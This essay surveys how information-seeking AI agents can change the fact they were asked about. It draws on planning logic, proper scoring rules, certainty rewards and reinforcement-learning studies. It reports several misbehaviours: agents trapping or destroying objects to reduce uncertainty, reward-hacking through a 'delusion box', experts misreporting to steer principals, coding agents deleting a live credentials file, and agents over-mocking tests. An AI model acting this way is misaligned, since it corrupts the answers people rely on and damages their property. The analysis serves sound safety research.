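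Both plans are acceptable because the goals were desire-like. The surgeon wants a sterile instrument, and whoever called about the packages wants a bomb that will not go off. But suppose an infection-control officer asks whether the instruments on a tray are sterile, in order to learn whether the hospital's cleaning routine works. Sterilising the tray would now be a mistake, even though the proposition and the available actions are the same. Smith and Weld choose between sensing and forcing on practical grounds. Sensing makes sense when looking takes little effort and acting takes a lot or is dangerous, and forcing may be the best option when looking is difficult or impossible. A planner with a know-whether goal will weigh the two the same way, because its goal doesn't record which kind of request it came from.

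Scherl and colleagues point out that a planner whose goal is to have block A on block B is also free to paint the blocks and glue them together. One remedy they mention is to require that plans contain no unnecessary actions. This would rule out gluing the blocks but not painting the door, because painting is how that plan achieves its goal.

### Whether painting counts as finding out

The natural reply is that an agent which paints a door may know the door's colour but hasn't found it out. Ordinary usage supports this. If I put the milk in the fridge, I know it is there, but it would be strange to say I found out.

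Anscombe's *Intention* offers an explanation based on Thomas Aquinas's idea that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", whereas speculative knowledge derives from the things known. She imagines a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing the site or receiving reports. If all goes well, he knows what is going up because he is having it built that way. An inspector who walks round the site may know the same things, but he learns them from the building. Similarly, the shopper can know that there is butter in the basket because he meant to put it there and did, while the detective has to watch.

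The painter's knowledge is the same kind as the director's, or close to it. A strict reader of Anscombe might say that the agent has practical knowledge only of what it is doing, and infers the colour of the finished door from what it knows about paint. Either way, its knowledge doesn't come from inspecting the door. So the reply is right about the words "find out", and a designer might try to write the contrast into the goal by requiring the agent to get its knowledge by observation.

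The agent can meet that requirement and still choose the answer, by painting the door and then looking at it. Its belief then comes from the door, through a working camera in good light. An agent can have both practical and observational knowledge of the same fact. Anscombe's director would have both if he visited the site and observed the building he ordered.

### Requiring the fact to cause the belief

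A designer might prefer a condition that doesn't mention kinds of knowledge. One simple proposal is that an agent finds out that p only if the fact that p causes its belief that p. This excludes an agent that paints the door and relies on its knowledge of paint, since it could be sure the door would be red before it was red, but not an agent that paints the door and then looks at it, because by then the red door causes the belief.

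The condition also works poorly when an agent reasons from causes to effects. Someone who remembers a fire in the grate last night can infer that smoke came out of the chimney, but the smoke played no part in producing that belief, since the fire produced both the smoke and the memory. The condition works well when an agent reasons from effects to causes, as when someone sees solidified lava and concludes that a volcano once erupted there.

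Alvin Goldman's "A Causal Theory of Knowing" (1967) allows for cases like these by requiring only a suitable causal connection between the fact and the belief, which can run through a common cause. That is reasonable for a theory of knowledge, but as an account of finding out it accepts even the painter that never looks, because the agent's decision to paint the door causes both the door to be red and the agent to believe that it is red. Requiring the fact itself to cause the belief would exclude the painter, but it would also rule out some ordinary inferences. Mathematical questions such as Hilbert's are also a problem for a causal account, because a theorem isn't an event that could cause anything. Goldman offered his theory only for empirical knowledge, because he thought the traditional analysis of knowledge was adequate for other truths.

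Testimony mostly fits the strict condition. If the owner has seen that the door is green and says so, the colour causes what the owner sees, and through it the owner's words and the agent's belief. It doesn't fit when a decorator says on Monday that the door will be red by Friday. The agent can learn Friday's colour in this way, but the decorator's plan is the cause of both the colour and the belief. This has the same causal structure as the painted door, except that the plan belongs to someone else, and in this case "finding out" seems the right description. So what disqualifies the painter cannot be the common cause alone. It has to matter that the cause is the agent's own decision. (A decorator who announces the colour is expressing an intention, and has no need to find it out.)

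Another limit of the causal condition is that it rules out only some lucky cases. Suppose an old register lists the door as red, the owner has since painted it green, and a later tenant happened to paint it red again. An agent that reads the register gets the right answer by luck. The causal condition correctly does not count this as finding out, because the door's present colour had no influence on the register. Now suppose red lamps make every green door in a street look red, and the agent happens to look at the only door that really is red. The fact causes the belief, but many philosophers would deny that the agent knows the door's colour, because it would have judged any of the other doors red too.

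A designer could respond by making the standard for knowledge stricter, for instance by requiring that the agent could not easily have been wrong. That deals with the lamps, but it makes painting more attractive, because an agent could hardly be wrong about the colour of a door it has just painted. Epistemologists usually add conditions to knowledge to exclude luck, and the painter isn't relying on luck. A stricter standard can therefore rule out hasty glances and still allow painting.

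Only the looker's final belief depends on the starting state. An agent that looks ends up believing "red" if it began in s₁ and "not red" if it began in s₂, while an agent that paints ends up believing "red" in both cases, even if it inspects its work afterwards. A know-whether goal cannot express this dependence, because a planner checks the goal against a single final situation, whereas the dependence relates several starting states to the beliefs they lead to. A designer who wants this dependence has to put a condition on the whole plan.

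Even a ban on influencing the fact during the inquiry would need some care. Someone who phones a friend to find out whether she is awake may wake her. When she answers, the caller knows that she is awake, possibly because of the call. The caller wasn't trying to wake her, and would have been just as satisfied to learn that she was asleep. But calling is a bad way to find out how she was sleeping, because it can change what the caller wants to know about, just as painting a door changes its colour.

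### Test goals and achievement goals

Some programming languages already distinguish between checking a condition and bringing it about. Anand Rao introduced AgentSpeak(L) in 1996 as a language for agents with beliefs, goals and a library of plans. A programmer writes an achievement goal with an exclamation mark, as in `!red(door)`, and a test goal with a question mark, as in `?red(door)`. An achievement goal makes the agent look for a plan the programmer has written for it, and the plan can include actions such as painting. A test goal makes the agent search its stored beliefs, and the test succeeds if the agent finds a match. A test such as `?colour(door, C)` also fills in the value of C.

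This does guarantee that when an agent runs a test goal and finds the belief it needs, it hasn't touched the door. The programmer has also marked which goals are requests for information. A designer could build further rules on that marking, much as Etzioni and colleagues did when they labelled Rodney's goals "satisfy" or "find-out".

The guarantee doesn't hold when the agent lacks the belief. In Jason, a widely used interpreter for an extended version of the language, a failed search can trigger a plan for getting the information. The programmer would normally write a plan that sends the agent to look at the door, but the language also allows one that paints the door red, records that it is red and returns "red" as the answer. Even a successful test shows only that the agent has a matching belief. The belief may be out of date, or an earlier plan may have made it true.

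GOLOG, the robot programming language that Scherl and colleagues extend, has a similar gap. A GOLOG test by definition ends in the situation where it began, so it cannot change anything. But the robot may reach a test without knowing whether the condition holds, as when it must decide whether to throw out a bowl that may contain a bad egg. The interpreter then inserts a step before the test, ACHIEVE(Kwhether(bad)), which requires the robot to reach a situation where it knows. In the omelette problem, the robot does this by inspecting or sniffing the bowl. But the inserted step is an achievement goal, and in general the robot may need to alter the world to carry it out.

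AgentSpeak is less exposed to the problem than a planner is, because a person normally writes its plans in advance, and few people would write a plan that finds out a door's color by painting the door. This protection depends on the programmer understanding the question, so it disappears if the agent composes its own plans and judges them only by whether it will end up knowing the answer.

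## How scoring an answer can reward changing the fact

A know-whether goal gives an agent no credit for being nearly sure. If the agent's only camera is right nine times in ten, it can never know a door's colour just by looking, and painting the door may be the only plan that achieves the goal. A numerical objective gives partial credit for a well-founded guess, so an agent can do fairly well by looking. Whether it looks or paints then depends on the penalty for each action.

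Suppose a door is equally likely to be red or blue, and a camera reports its colour correctly 90 per cent of the time. Looking carries a penalty of 0.01, and a second look in the same light would only repeat the first reading. Painting the door red always works and carries a penalty of 0.05. The agent then states its credence that the door is red, and the designer scores it by Brier loss, the squared difference between that credence and the truth, which is 1 if the door is red when the agent answers and 0 if it is blue. The agent tries to minimise its expected loss plus penalties.

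- If it guesses, its credence is 0.5 and its loss is 0.25 whatever the colour.
- If it looks, it has a credence of 0.9 in the colour that the camera reports. Its loss is 0.1² = 0.01 when the camera is right and 0.9² = 0.81 when the camera is wrong, which averages 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. With the cost of looking, the total is 0.10.
- If it paints, it can be certain that the door is red. Its loss is 0, and the total is 0.05.

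So the agent paints the door. Blue paint would do just as well, since nothing in the objective favours red.

The agent would look instead if the penalty for painting were 0.11. With a camera that is right with probability q, the expected loss after looking is q(1 − q), and looking becomes the better choice once q exceeds about 0.96. Independent readings would help too, because an agent that kept looking until one colour was two readings ahead would expect a total penalty of only about 0.036. But in all these cases the agent leaves the door alone only because looking has a lower expected penalty than painting. Painting is worthwhile at all because the designer scores the answer against the door's final colour rather than its original colour, which paint can't change.

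### What a proper scoring rule leaves out

Brier loss is a proper scoring rule, which may sound like a safeguard. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the correct probabilities, and strictly proper if every incorrect report has a worse expected score. Someone paid according to a strictly proper rule has no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

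Some algebra shows how far this protection goes. Let p be the agent's credence that the door is red, and r the credence it reports. Its expected Brier loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (r − p)² penalises an agent for reporting a probability other than the one it believes, and is zero when r = p. The term p(1 − p) remains even if the agent is honest. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and 0 when the agent is certain. Glenn Brier introduced his score in 1950 to assess weather forecasts. Forecasters can't change the weather, so they can reduce p(1 − p) only by learning more about it. An agent with a brush can also reduce it by painting the door, which makes the agent more certain of the door's colour. Properness doesn't discourage this, because it concerns only the first term, which is zero for an agent that paints the door and reports its belief honestly.

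The theory of scoring rules excluded this possibility from the start. Boeken and colleagues quote John McCarthy's 1956 paper, which assumes that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The principal is whoever asked for the forecast.

Choosing a different proper rule doesn't remove the incentive to change the fact. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a theorem by Gneiting and Raftery that a rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex function. That function gives an honest forecaster's expected score. A strictly convex curve sags below the straight line between any two of its points, so at least one of its ends is higher than its middle. So under every strictly proper rule, an agent that thinks the two colours equally likely would raise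 its expected score by making at least one of them certain, if doing so had no drawbacks. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an incentive to make outcomes more predictable undesirable even in a forecaster whose predictions are roughly accurate. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules don't deter an expert from manipulating the world.

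A designer might instead reduce the weight of the loss. At 0.4 of the former weight, looking carries a total penalty of 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.046, which is just less than the penalty for painting, so the agent looks. Below a weight of 0.0625, the agent guesses, because looking no longer reduces the loss enough to offset its own penalty of 0.01. The designer therefore has to find a weight at which the agent looks rather than guesses or paints, which means knowing the penalty for painting and for every other way to change the door.

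Human forecasters can face the same temptation. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*, discuss prediction markets, which in effect pay people for forecasting events correctly. A market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on whether a product will be released successfully may encourage sabotage. Shi and colleagues characterise the proper scoring rules that don't reward acts against the principal's interests. A simple example is the negative of the Brier loss, plus 1 if the release succeeds. An honest employee who gives the release a probability p of succeeding then expects a score of p − p(1 − p) = p², which sabotage would lower.

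This works because the company prefers one outcome. The employee still gains by influencing the release, but only in the direction that the company wants. Someone who asks what colour a door is has no such preference, and a bonus for red would only reward painting the door red. The questioner needs a rule under which the answerer gains nothing by making either colour more likely, but the convexity of strictly proper rules makes that impossible.

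An agent can also change the fact indirectly, if somebody acts on its advice. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* considers an expert that predicts the result of each action open to a principal. If the expert is scored on accuracy, it gains by steering the principal towards the action with the most predictable result, whether or not that action is the best one. If it does this by making the alternatives sound worse than it believes they are, it is reporting falsely to influence the fact that will determine its score.

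### Rewarding certainty directly

Some objectives reward the agent for being certain, without scoring an answer. They were developed from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the whole state of the world. The agent keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each state s. In an ordinary POMDP, the agent's rewards depend on the actual state and its actions.

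Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), argued that this suits tasks such as surveillance badly. An agent can work out where a hidden object is by searching every other place, without ever seeing the object. What has changed is the agent's knowledge, and a reward that looks only at the current state and action can't register it. They therefore let the reward depend on the belief state. One of their examples is negative entropy,

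ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σ b(s) log₂ b(s),

where |S| is the number of possible states. This is 0 when the agent finds all the states equally likely, and greatest when it is certain of one.

The door has two possible states, so the reward is 0 at the start, about 0.53 after looking and 1 after painting. If the penalty for each action is in the same units as the reward, looking nets 0.52 and painting nets 0.95, so the agent paints.

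The rule for updating beliefs shows why the reward can't tell the two apart. After action a and observation o, the agent's new belief in a state s′ is proportional to

O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s),

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action turns s into s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o once the world is in s′. Looking sharpens the belief through O and painting does so through T, but the reward, like a know-whether goal, depends only on the belief that results.

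The reward for certainty also doesn't depend on whether the agent is right. An agent with an accurate model of its camera will be right about as often as its credences imply, but an agent that wrongly thinks its camera is infallible would get the full reward even when it is certain of the wrong colour. Brier loss would at least penalise that mistake.

Araya-López and colleagues consider the objection that information is always a means to an end, so a well-defined problem should reward that end. They reply that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it, for instance when they send an agent to explore an area and don't know what to expect there. People also often ask questions before deciding what to do with the answers. But this separation can remove the agent's only reason, apart from the price of paint, not to paint the door. An agent rewarded for guiding visitors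 who know a house by its blue door would lose reward by painting it red, but an agent rewarded for certainty about the colour would not.

Researchers still use the formalism. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) applies it to a quantity from active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience.

### What agents did under such rewards

The calculations describe ideal agents, but researchers have also trained agents on rewards of this kind. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for reaching unsurprising states. During each episode, they fitted a statistical model to the states the agent had met so far, and the reward for a new state was the logarithm of its probability under that model. The basic method assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it has little to gain from finding things out and reduces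 surprise mainly by changing its surroundings or its place in them.

In Tetris, where falling blocks otherwise pile up in new patterns, the SMiRL agents learned to clear rows. After 3,000 epochs of training, they played almost perfectly, as well as agents trained directly on not losing. In two games based on the shooter Doom, they learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Berseth and colleagues also compared the entropy of the states each agent visited with that of an agent acting at random. In Tetris, entropy was 11.9 lower for SMiRL agents and 1.5 higher for novelty-seeking agents. In one of the Doom games, it was 43.1 lower for SMiRL agents and 0.3 lower for novelty-seeking agents.

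This shows that a reward for predictability can be enough to teach an agent to control its surroundings, though it isn't inverted fit, since nobody had asked these agents a question and there was no target fact. Berseth and colleagues suggest that such a reward might also make agents safer by discouraging unusual behaviour that the designer probably didn't intend. Their own results give some reason to doubt this. In a maze with pursuing enemies, an agent with an added bonus for exploring accepted more surprise early on, while it searched for the doors to a safe room, in exchange for much less surprise later. Painting a door is likewise unusual only once, so the reward might not discourage it.

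In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) hid part of the world from the agent, so that it could reduce uncertainty either by observing or by changing things. In their example, a goat has wandered out of view. An agent whose goal is to stay certain of the goat's position will first find it and then build a fence around it. If a farmer had asked where the goat likes to graze, the fence would prevent the agent from finding out, because the goat could no longer roam freely.

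They tested this in three simulated environments:

- In a grid of 15 by 15 cells, a wall separates an empty room from a room with five moving particles. The agent sees only the 5 by 5 area around it, and it can "tag" a particle, which stops it permanently.
- In a three-dimensional room, the agent can freeze a bouncing box or trap it against a wall.
- In a Doom arena, the agent can turn on the spot and shoot approaching monsters.

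Each training method produced three agents from different random starts, and each agent then played 50 test episodes. The agents' behavior depended heavily on the exact reward. The main reward, IC2, is higher when an agent's current belief stays close to the beliefs it has held so far in the episode. Agents trained with it found and stopped the particles, froze the box and shot the monsters. SMiRL agents that judged surprise by their limited view tended to hide in the empty room, where nothing moved. Agents rewarded for information gain looked for the moving objects and watched them, but mostly left them alone. A reward for certainty, the negative entropy of the agent's current belief, is the closest to the one that Araya-López and colleagues proposed. In the Doom arena, agents with this reward shot the monsters they could see and then kept their view on the area they had just cleared, though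 they were less thorough than agents with some of the other rewards.

If someone had asked where the particles were, tagging them would have been a case of inverted fit, because tagging changes where they will be. An agent that hides in the empty room avoids finding out, without changing the fact, the evidence or the report.

Information-gain agents can be rewarded for changing the fact, even though they seem to be what a questioner would want. The reward measures how much an observation changes the belief that the agent already had after choosing its action. Painting a door therefore earns nothing, because the agent expects to see red and does, while looking at an unpainted door earns about 0.53 bits. Once the agent knows the colour, another look earns nothing either. If it had a sprayer that picked a colour at random, it could spray the door, look again and earn another 0.53 bits, as often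 as it liked. The agent wouldn't be making the fact suit an answer, but it would still ruin the door. Rhinehart and colleagues saw a milder version in the Doom arena, where information-gain agents kept a nearby monster in the centre of their view because its movements were hard to predict. They also note that such an agent may cause chaotic events that it only partly understands.

All of this took place in small simulations, where the researchers had supplied the tools for control. They warned that elsewhere, several robots with IC2-type rewards would probably learn to trap or disable one another, and that an agent among living things might trap or destroy them, because that would remove its uncertainty about what they will do.

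*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) later applied the idea to a more practical task, managing energy demand through prices. It gave a simulated agent a SMiRL reward, with a weight of about 0.12, on top of its usual one. Energy use became more consistent than without the extra reward. A power company may want steadier demand, but the same reward would be a poor choice for an agent meant to find out how people use energy.

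### The opposite error

An agent with a desire-like goal can also go wrong by changing its own input instead of the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors, which the agent can program to replace its real input with any other input. They considered four ideal agents with unlimited computing power and argued that three would use the box.

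A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1 from then on. It does this, at the latest, once its credence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it expects otherwise. If r̄ is 0.5, any credence above two thirds is enough. A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a condition on its observations, programs the box to show the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If told to make a green door red, it would show itself a red door and leave the real one green. A prediction-seeking agent, which is rewarded for guessing its next observation, programs the box to show something trivially easy to guess.

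The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, whose reward comes from ruling out as many possible worlds as it can. It won't use the box consistently, because it learns nothing about the world behind the box from signals it wrote itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these arguments use formal notation but aren't complete proofs. Even if they hold, an agent that resists the box may still change facts. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker chooses actions that make its observations as unpredictable as possible, so it resembles the information-gain agent with its random sprayer.

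The reinforcement learner and the goal-seeker tamper with evidence. The prediction-seeker is harder to classify because its case depends on what the designer was asking. If the designer wanted predictions about the world beyond the box, the agent has tampered with evidence. If the designer asked only what the sensors would show next, the sensor reading is the target fact, and making it predictable is inverted fit.

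*Model-based Utility Functions* proposes computing the agent's score from its model of the world instead of from its raw observations. That suits a goal such as making the door red, since an agent that knows it is looking at a fake image knows that the door is still green. For a question about the door's colour, it brings back the original difficulty, because an agent scored on the door itself can raise its score by painting the door. A designer therefore has to settle which direction of fit the request has before choosing what to score the agent against.

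### Language-model agents asked to test or explain

Agents built on language models take instructions in ordinary words rather than as a formula for Brier loss, so they might recognise from the wording that they are being asked to find something out. Several studies from 2026 bear on whether they do, though most measure something other than inverted fit.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUITester*, asked agents that operate phone apps to report any defects they came across. They collected 26 real defects from 12 Android apps and wrote 143 tasks. Some tasks led the agent straight to a defect, and others could be completed only by passing through one. When a button didn't respond, agents often looked for another route to their goal, which Gao and colleagues attribute to training that rewards finishing tasks. Agents also tended to mistake faults in the app for errors in their own clicking.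 The best existing agent detected the defect in 16.7 per cent of tasks on an average run, another detected it in 2.8 per cent, and a smaller version of the second found none.

For these agents, the desire-like goal of finishing the task seems to have displaced the belief-like goal of finding what was wrong with the app. They altered neither the app nor the measure, so the result isn't inverted fit or tampering. It isn't lying either, unless their silence counts as a report that the app works. Some of the failures must also come from limited ability, since the agents used fairly small open models that could miss a defect or never reach it.

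Gao and colleagues then gave the job of checking to separate components. One agent carried out the steps, a second stopped it whenever the app responded oddly, and a third decided whether the app or the agent was at fault. With the same model carrying out the steps, detection rose from 16.7 to 28.1 per cent. The gain can't all be attributed to separating the two goals, because the added components ran on different models and the system also had a planner that probed for defects.

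*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) looks at how agents write the tests themselves. A mock is a stand-in for a real part of a program, such as a pretend payment service that accepts every card. Mocks keep tests fast and repeatable, but a test that uses one gives little evidence about the part the mock replaces. The paper found that coding agents added mocks in 36 per cent of their test commits (saved sets of changes to tests), compared with 26 per cent for others. Within the same projects, the figures were 36 and 28 per cent.

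If the tests are there to show whether the whole program works, too much mocking weakens the evidence without changing the program. This is closest to a mild form of evidence tampering. The figures don't establish that any agent added mocks to get a pass, or that the extra mocks were bad choices. People may also give agents different kinds of testing work from the work they do themselves.

Coding agents can change what they are asked about. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which someone asks for a directory of five files to be tidied. Three of the four agents in the example, which included Claude Code and Codex CLI, deleted an old settings file that held the only copy of the credentials for a live system. The request was desire-like, since nobody had asked the agents to find anything out, and the harm came from carrying it too far, much as with the planner that frees disk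 space by erasing irreplaceable documents.

The closest case to the painted door is in the grading instructions of *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026). The grader has to decide whether each thing a developer says to a coding agent is a question or a request. "Could you add the retry logic?" is a polite request, while "how would you add the retry logic?" is a question. If a developer asks "why is this slow?", the agent should give a diagnosis. Under the rule "A critique is not a work order," rewriting the function to make it faster counts against the agent, even if the agent wrote the function, because the developer hasn't yet decided whether the diagnosis is right or the fix is worth making.

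An agent that rewrites the function shows inverted fit, since the code is no longer slow, but its reason may differ from the painter's. The painter changes the door to make its answer accurate. The coding agent may think that anyone who complains about slow code wants it fixed, which is often true. Having a developer ask "how slow is this?" would help separate the two explanations. If the agent speeds up the function before reporting its running time, but says so and gives the old figure too, it has probably just been too eager to help. If it gives only the new figure, its answer is accurate, but the developer can't tell from it how slow the code was.

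## Asking how things stood when the question was put

One remedy is to specify the time the question is about. If an owner asks at noon what colour a door is, the agent must find out its colour at noon, which later painting can't change. Golden and Weld (1996), in *Representing Sensing Actions*, introduced a way to express this in a planner's goals, and Golden used it two years later in a planner for software robots. The designer labels a goal "initially", which requires the agent to know, by the end of its plan, whether the condition held when it received the goal.

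Golden's language also has a "satisfy" label, like the one on some goals of the Unix robot Rodney. With that label, "find out whether myfile is in the directory tex" is an ordinary know-whether goal, and an agent could achieve it by moving the file into the directory. With the label "initially", moving the file is useless, since the agent still wouldn't know where the file had been.

The same logic that shows how painting achieves a know-whether goal also shows why painting without looking fails to achieve the dated version. After painting without looking, the agent still considers two histories possible, one that began with a red door (s₁) and one that began with a green door (s₂). Both end with a red door, which was enough for the undated goal, but the agent doesn't know whether the door was red at the start, so the dated goal fails. If the agent instead looks, sees green and then paints,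 only do(paint, do(look, s₂)) remains possible. That history began with a green door, so the agent achieves the dated goal even though the door is now red.

Adding a date to the goal therefore makes the agent's final belief depend on the starting state, which a know-whether goal without a date couldn't require. The designer can do this without mentioning observation, causes or kinds of knowledge.

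Attaching dates is more lenient than the "find-out" label on Rodney's goals, under which the agent could not change the fact in question. Golden gives the example of asking an agent to find the file currently named paper.tex and rename it kr.tex. If the agent were forbidden to change the name, it could find the file but not rename it. With dates, the name at the start identifies the file, and the agent has to make the name at the end kr.tex.

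Golden (1999), in *Acting on information*, later introduced a notation based on this pattern. The left side of a goal describes the world before the plan, and the right side the world after it. Suppose a user wants a file that lists everyone who has sent them a message with "MAKE MONEY FAST" in the subject line. The left side refers to the messages that had arrived before the plan started, so the agent can't shorten its task by deleting some of them. It could still meet the goal by listing every correspondent, since that list would include all the right addresses. Golden therefore adds a strict form, under which an address belongs on the list if and only if its owner sent such a message.

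### Scoring the door on its original colour

The same change repairs the scored objective. In the Brier loss example, with penalties of 0.01 for looking and 0.05 for painting, suppose the designer instead scores the agent's credence against the colour the door had when the owner asked.

- If the agent guesses, its loss is 0.25, as before.
- If it looks, its expected loss is 0.09, and the total is still 0.10.
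- If it paints without looking, it has learned nothing about the original colour. Its loss is 0.25, and the total is 0.30.
- If it looks and then paints, the total is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.15.

So the agent looks and leaves the door alone. Painting first and then looking would be worst, at 0.31, because the camera would show only the new paint.

An honest agent's expected loss is still p(1 − p), but p is now its credence about a past colour, and painting can't push that towards 0 or 1. McCarthy's assumption that the forecaster has no influence over the event is true again, since the event is over. The designer also no longer has to get the penalties right, because any penalty on painting means the agent does better by not painting. If the light fails and the camera is right only half the time, the expected total is 0.26 for looking and 0.25 for guessing, so the agent reports a credence of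 0.5, whereas under the old objective it would have painted the door.

If painting carried no penalty, though, the agent would be indifferent between only looking and looking and then painting, because the date removes its reason to paint without giving it a reason not to.

Someone also has to know the noon colour to compute this score. The designer can store it in a simulation, but with a real door someone has to note the colour before the agent starts work. An owner who asks for the noon colour but checks the answer against the door that evening is still using the old objective, and an agent trained on those checks could learn to paint the door.

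### Working back from a dead lawn

Sometimes an agent can't observe a fact and has to infer it from something it can see. Petrick and Bacchus (2004), in *Extending the Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, describe a planner called PKS and give it a problem with a healthy lawn and a bottle of liquid that may be poisonous. The agent can't test the liquid for poison directly. It can pour some on the lawn, which kills the grass if the liquid is poisonous and otherwise does nothing, and it can check whether the lawn is dead.

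The plan is to pour and then check. Let W₀ be the world before pouring, W₁ the world after pouring and W₂ the world after checking. Suppose the agent finds the lawn dead:

1. The lawn is dead in W₂. Checking doesn't kill grass, so it was already dead in W₁.
2. It was alive in W₀, so pouring killed it.
3. Pouring kills the lawn only if the liquid is poisonous, so the liquid was poisonous in W₀.
4. Neither pouring nor checking alters the liquid, so it is still poisonous in W₁ and W₂.

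If the lawn is alive in W₂, it was alive in W₁ too. Pouring didn't kill it, so the liquid was harmless from the start. Either way, the agent learns whether the liquid was poisonous at the start, and before the agent opens the bottle, PKS can establish that the plan will work. Petrick and Bacchus call this kind of reasoning postdiction. Step 2 depends on knowing that the lawn started out alive. If it might have been dead already, finding it dead afterwards doesn't show that the liquid is poisonous.

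If the agent pours a second liquid on the lawn before checking the effect of the first, and the grass dies, it can't tell which liquid was poisonous, though surviving grass would still show that neither was. An agent that has to find out about the first liquid therefore has a reason to check the lawn before opening the second bottle.

The inference rests on two assumptions, which Petrick and Bacchus take from Golden and Weld. The agent must know everything that its actions do and don't do, and its actions must be the only source of change in the world. Petrick and Bacchus don't regard the first as restrictive, because an action with random effects can always be redescribed as a predictable action in an uncertain starting state. This handles randomness that the agent's model includes, but not mistakes in the model. If the poison takes a week to work and the agent believes it takes an hour,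 the agent will check too early and conclude that the liquid is safe. Petrick and Bacchus are more cautious about the second assumption, since other agents or nature may be changing the world at the same time. If frost or a neighbour's weedkiller kills the lawn overnight, the agent will wrongly conclude that the liquid killed it.

PKS can also solve the painted door problem. Petrick and Bacchus let a goal refer to the initial state, the final state or every state that the plan passes through. For the door, they ask for a plan that leaves the agent knowing the door's colour and never changes it. PKS finds a one-step plan, which is to look at the door. It rejects painting because its rules don't carry facts about colour back past a step that changes colour, so it can't establish the original colour. A goal about the initial colour alone would exclude painting the door without looking first,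 for the same reason, but it would let the agent look and then paint.

The extra reasoning takes little time on problems of this size. For a plan with n possible outcomes and at most d steps along any path, PKS tests its rules at most on the order of nd² times. It solved many of the examples in less than a millisecond or two, too fast for its timers to measure. Petrick and Bacchus get this speed by limiting what PKS can represent. For instance, when two liquids have been poured on the lawn and the grass has died, PKS can't store the conclusion that at least one of them is poisonous.

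### Learning about a world and changing it

Research on belief change makes a distinction that matches the difference between looking and painting. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, a chapter in Gärdenfors (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon separate revision, which takes in new information about a static world, from update, which keeps beliefs current when the world changes. A payroll database needs updating when Joe gets a 5 per cent pay rise, and a robot needs to update its beliefs to reflect its own actions. Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that the standard rules for rational revision need drastic changes to describe updates.

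Observing that something is true and making it true can lead to different conclusions from the same new belief. Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of two doors is red. If it looks at the left door and sees red, it should conclude that the right door isn't red. If it paints the left door red instead, it should conclude nothing about the right door, which may also be red.

To answer a question about the past, an agent has to revise its beliefs, though it may also have to update them along the way. In the lawn example, it updates after pouring the liquid, because the grass may now be dead, and revises after checking the grass, when it learns about both the grass and the liquid. Boutilier (1995), in *Generalized Update*, argues that routine belief change involves elements of both revision and update, and that each is too restrictive alone.

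In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern find the usual contrast between static and changing worlds somewhat misleading. They argue that revision needs statements whose truth doesn't change, and that adding a date to a statement can fix its truth. "The block is on the table" may be true now and false later, but "At time 0 the block is on the table" keeps the same truth value. They take a model of update and replace each statement with a series of dated ones. The result meets all but one of the standard requirements for revision. It doesn't guarantee that the agent can rank all the possibilities in a single order of plausibility, a requirement that some variants of revision also drop.

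This helps to explain why the label "initially" works, but a date alone isn't enough. "The door is red at one o'clock" is also a dated statement whose truth doesn't change, but an agent with a paintbrush can still make it true or false at noon. The date has to fall before the agent's first chance to influence the fact.

### When a belief is formed and what it is about

Early in 1998, several researchers argued in an online newsletter about whether acting should change one's beliefs about the past (*Discussion about Ontologies for actions and change*, Geffner and Shanahan, 1998). Hector Geffner held that it shouldn't, at least when the action comes from outside the model. Pat Hayes replied with the example of a hot cup of coffee on a table in an empty house, from which anyone would infer that somebody had been there recently. Geffner and David Poole answered that seeing the coffee is an observation,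 not an action. You learn nothing about the past by dropping a cup, though you may learn that it was made of glass by seeing it break. Judea Pearl added that someone who pours water on a driveway shouldn't conclude from the wet surface that it has rained.

Pearl thought most readers would agree that observations change beliefs about a static world, while actions change the world itself. Hayes doubted that the line between sensing and acting was necessary or even coherent, since people monitor almost everything they do and often have to act in order to observe. Pearl took this to mean that Hayes identified the world with one's beliefs about it. Hayes (1998) denied this in *Ontologies for actions and change*, explaining that the time a belief is about "need bear no simple relation" to the time when someone forms it. Hayes compared this to databases that keep two dates for an entry, roughly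 when the fact held (the valid time) and when somebody recorded it (the transaction time).

A designer can accept much of what both sides say. The agent learns nothing from pouring the liquid until it checks the grass, as Geffner and Poole would insist. What it then learns is about a time before it poured, as Hayes's two dates allow. Pearl's driveway example is similar to the painted door, since an agent that sees red after painting the door red shouldn't infer that the door was red before.

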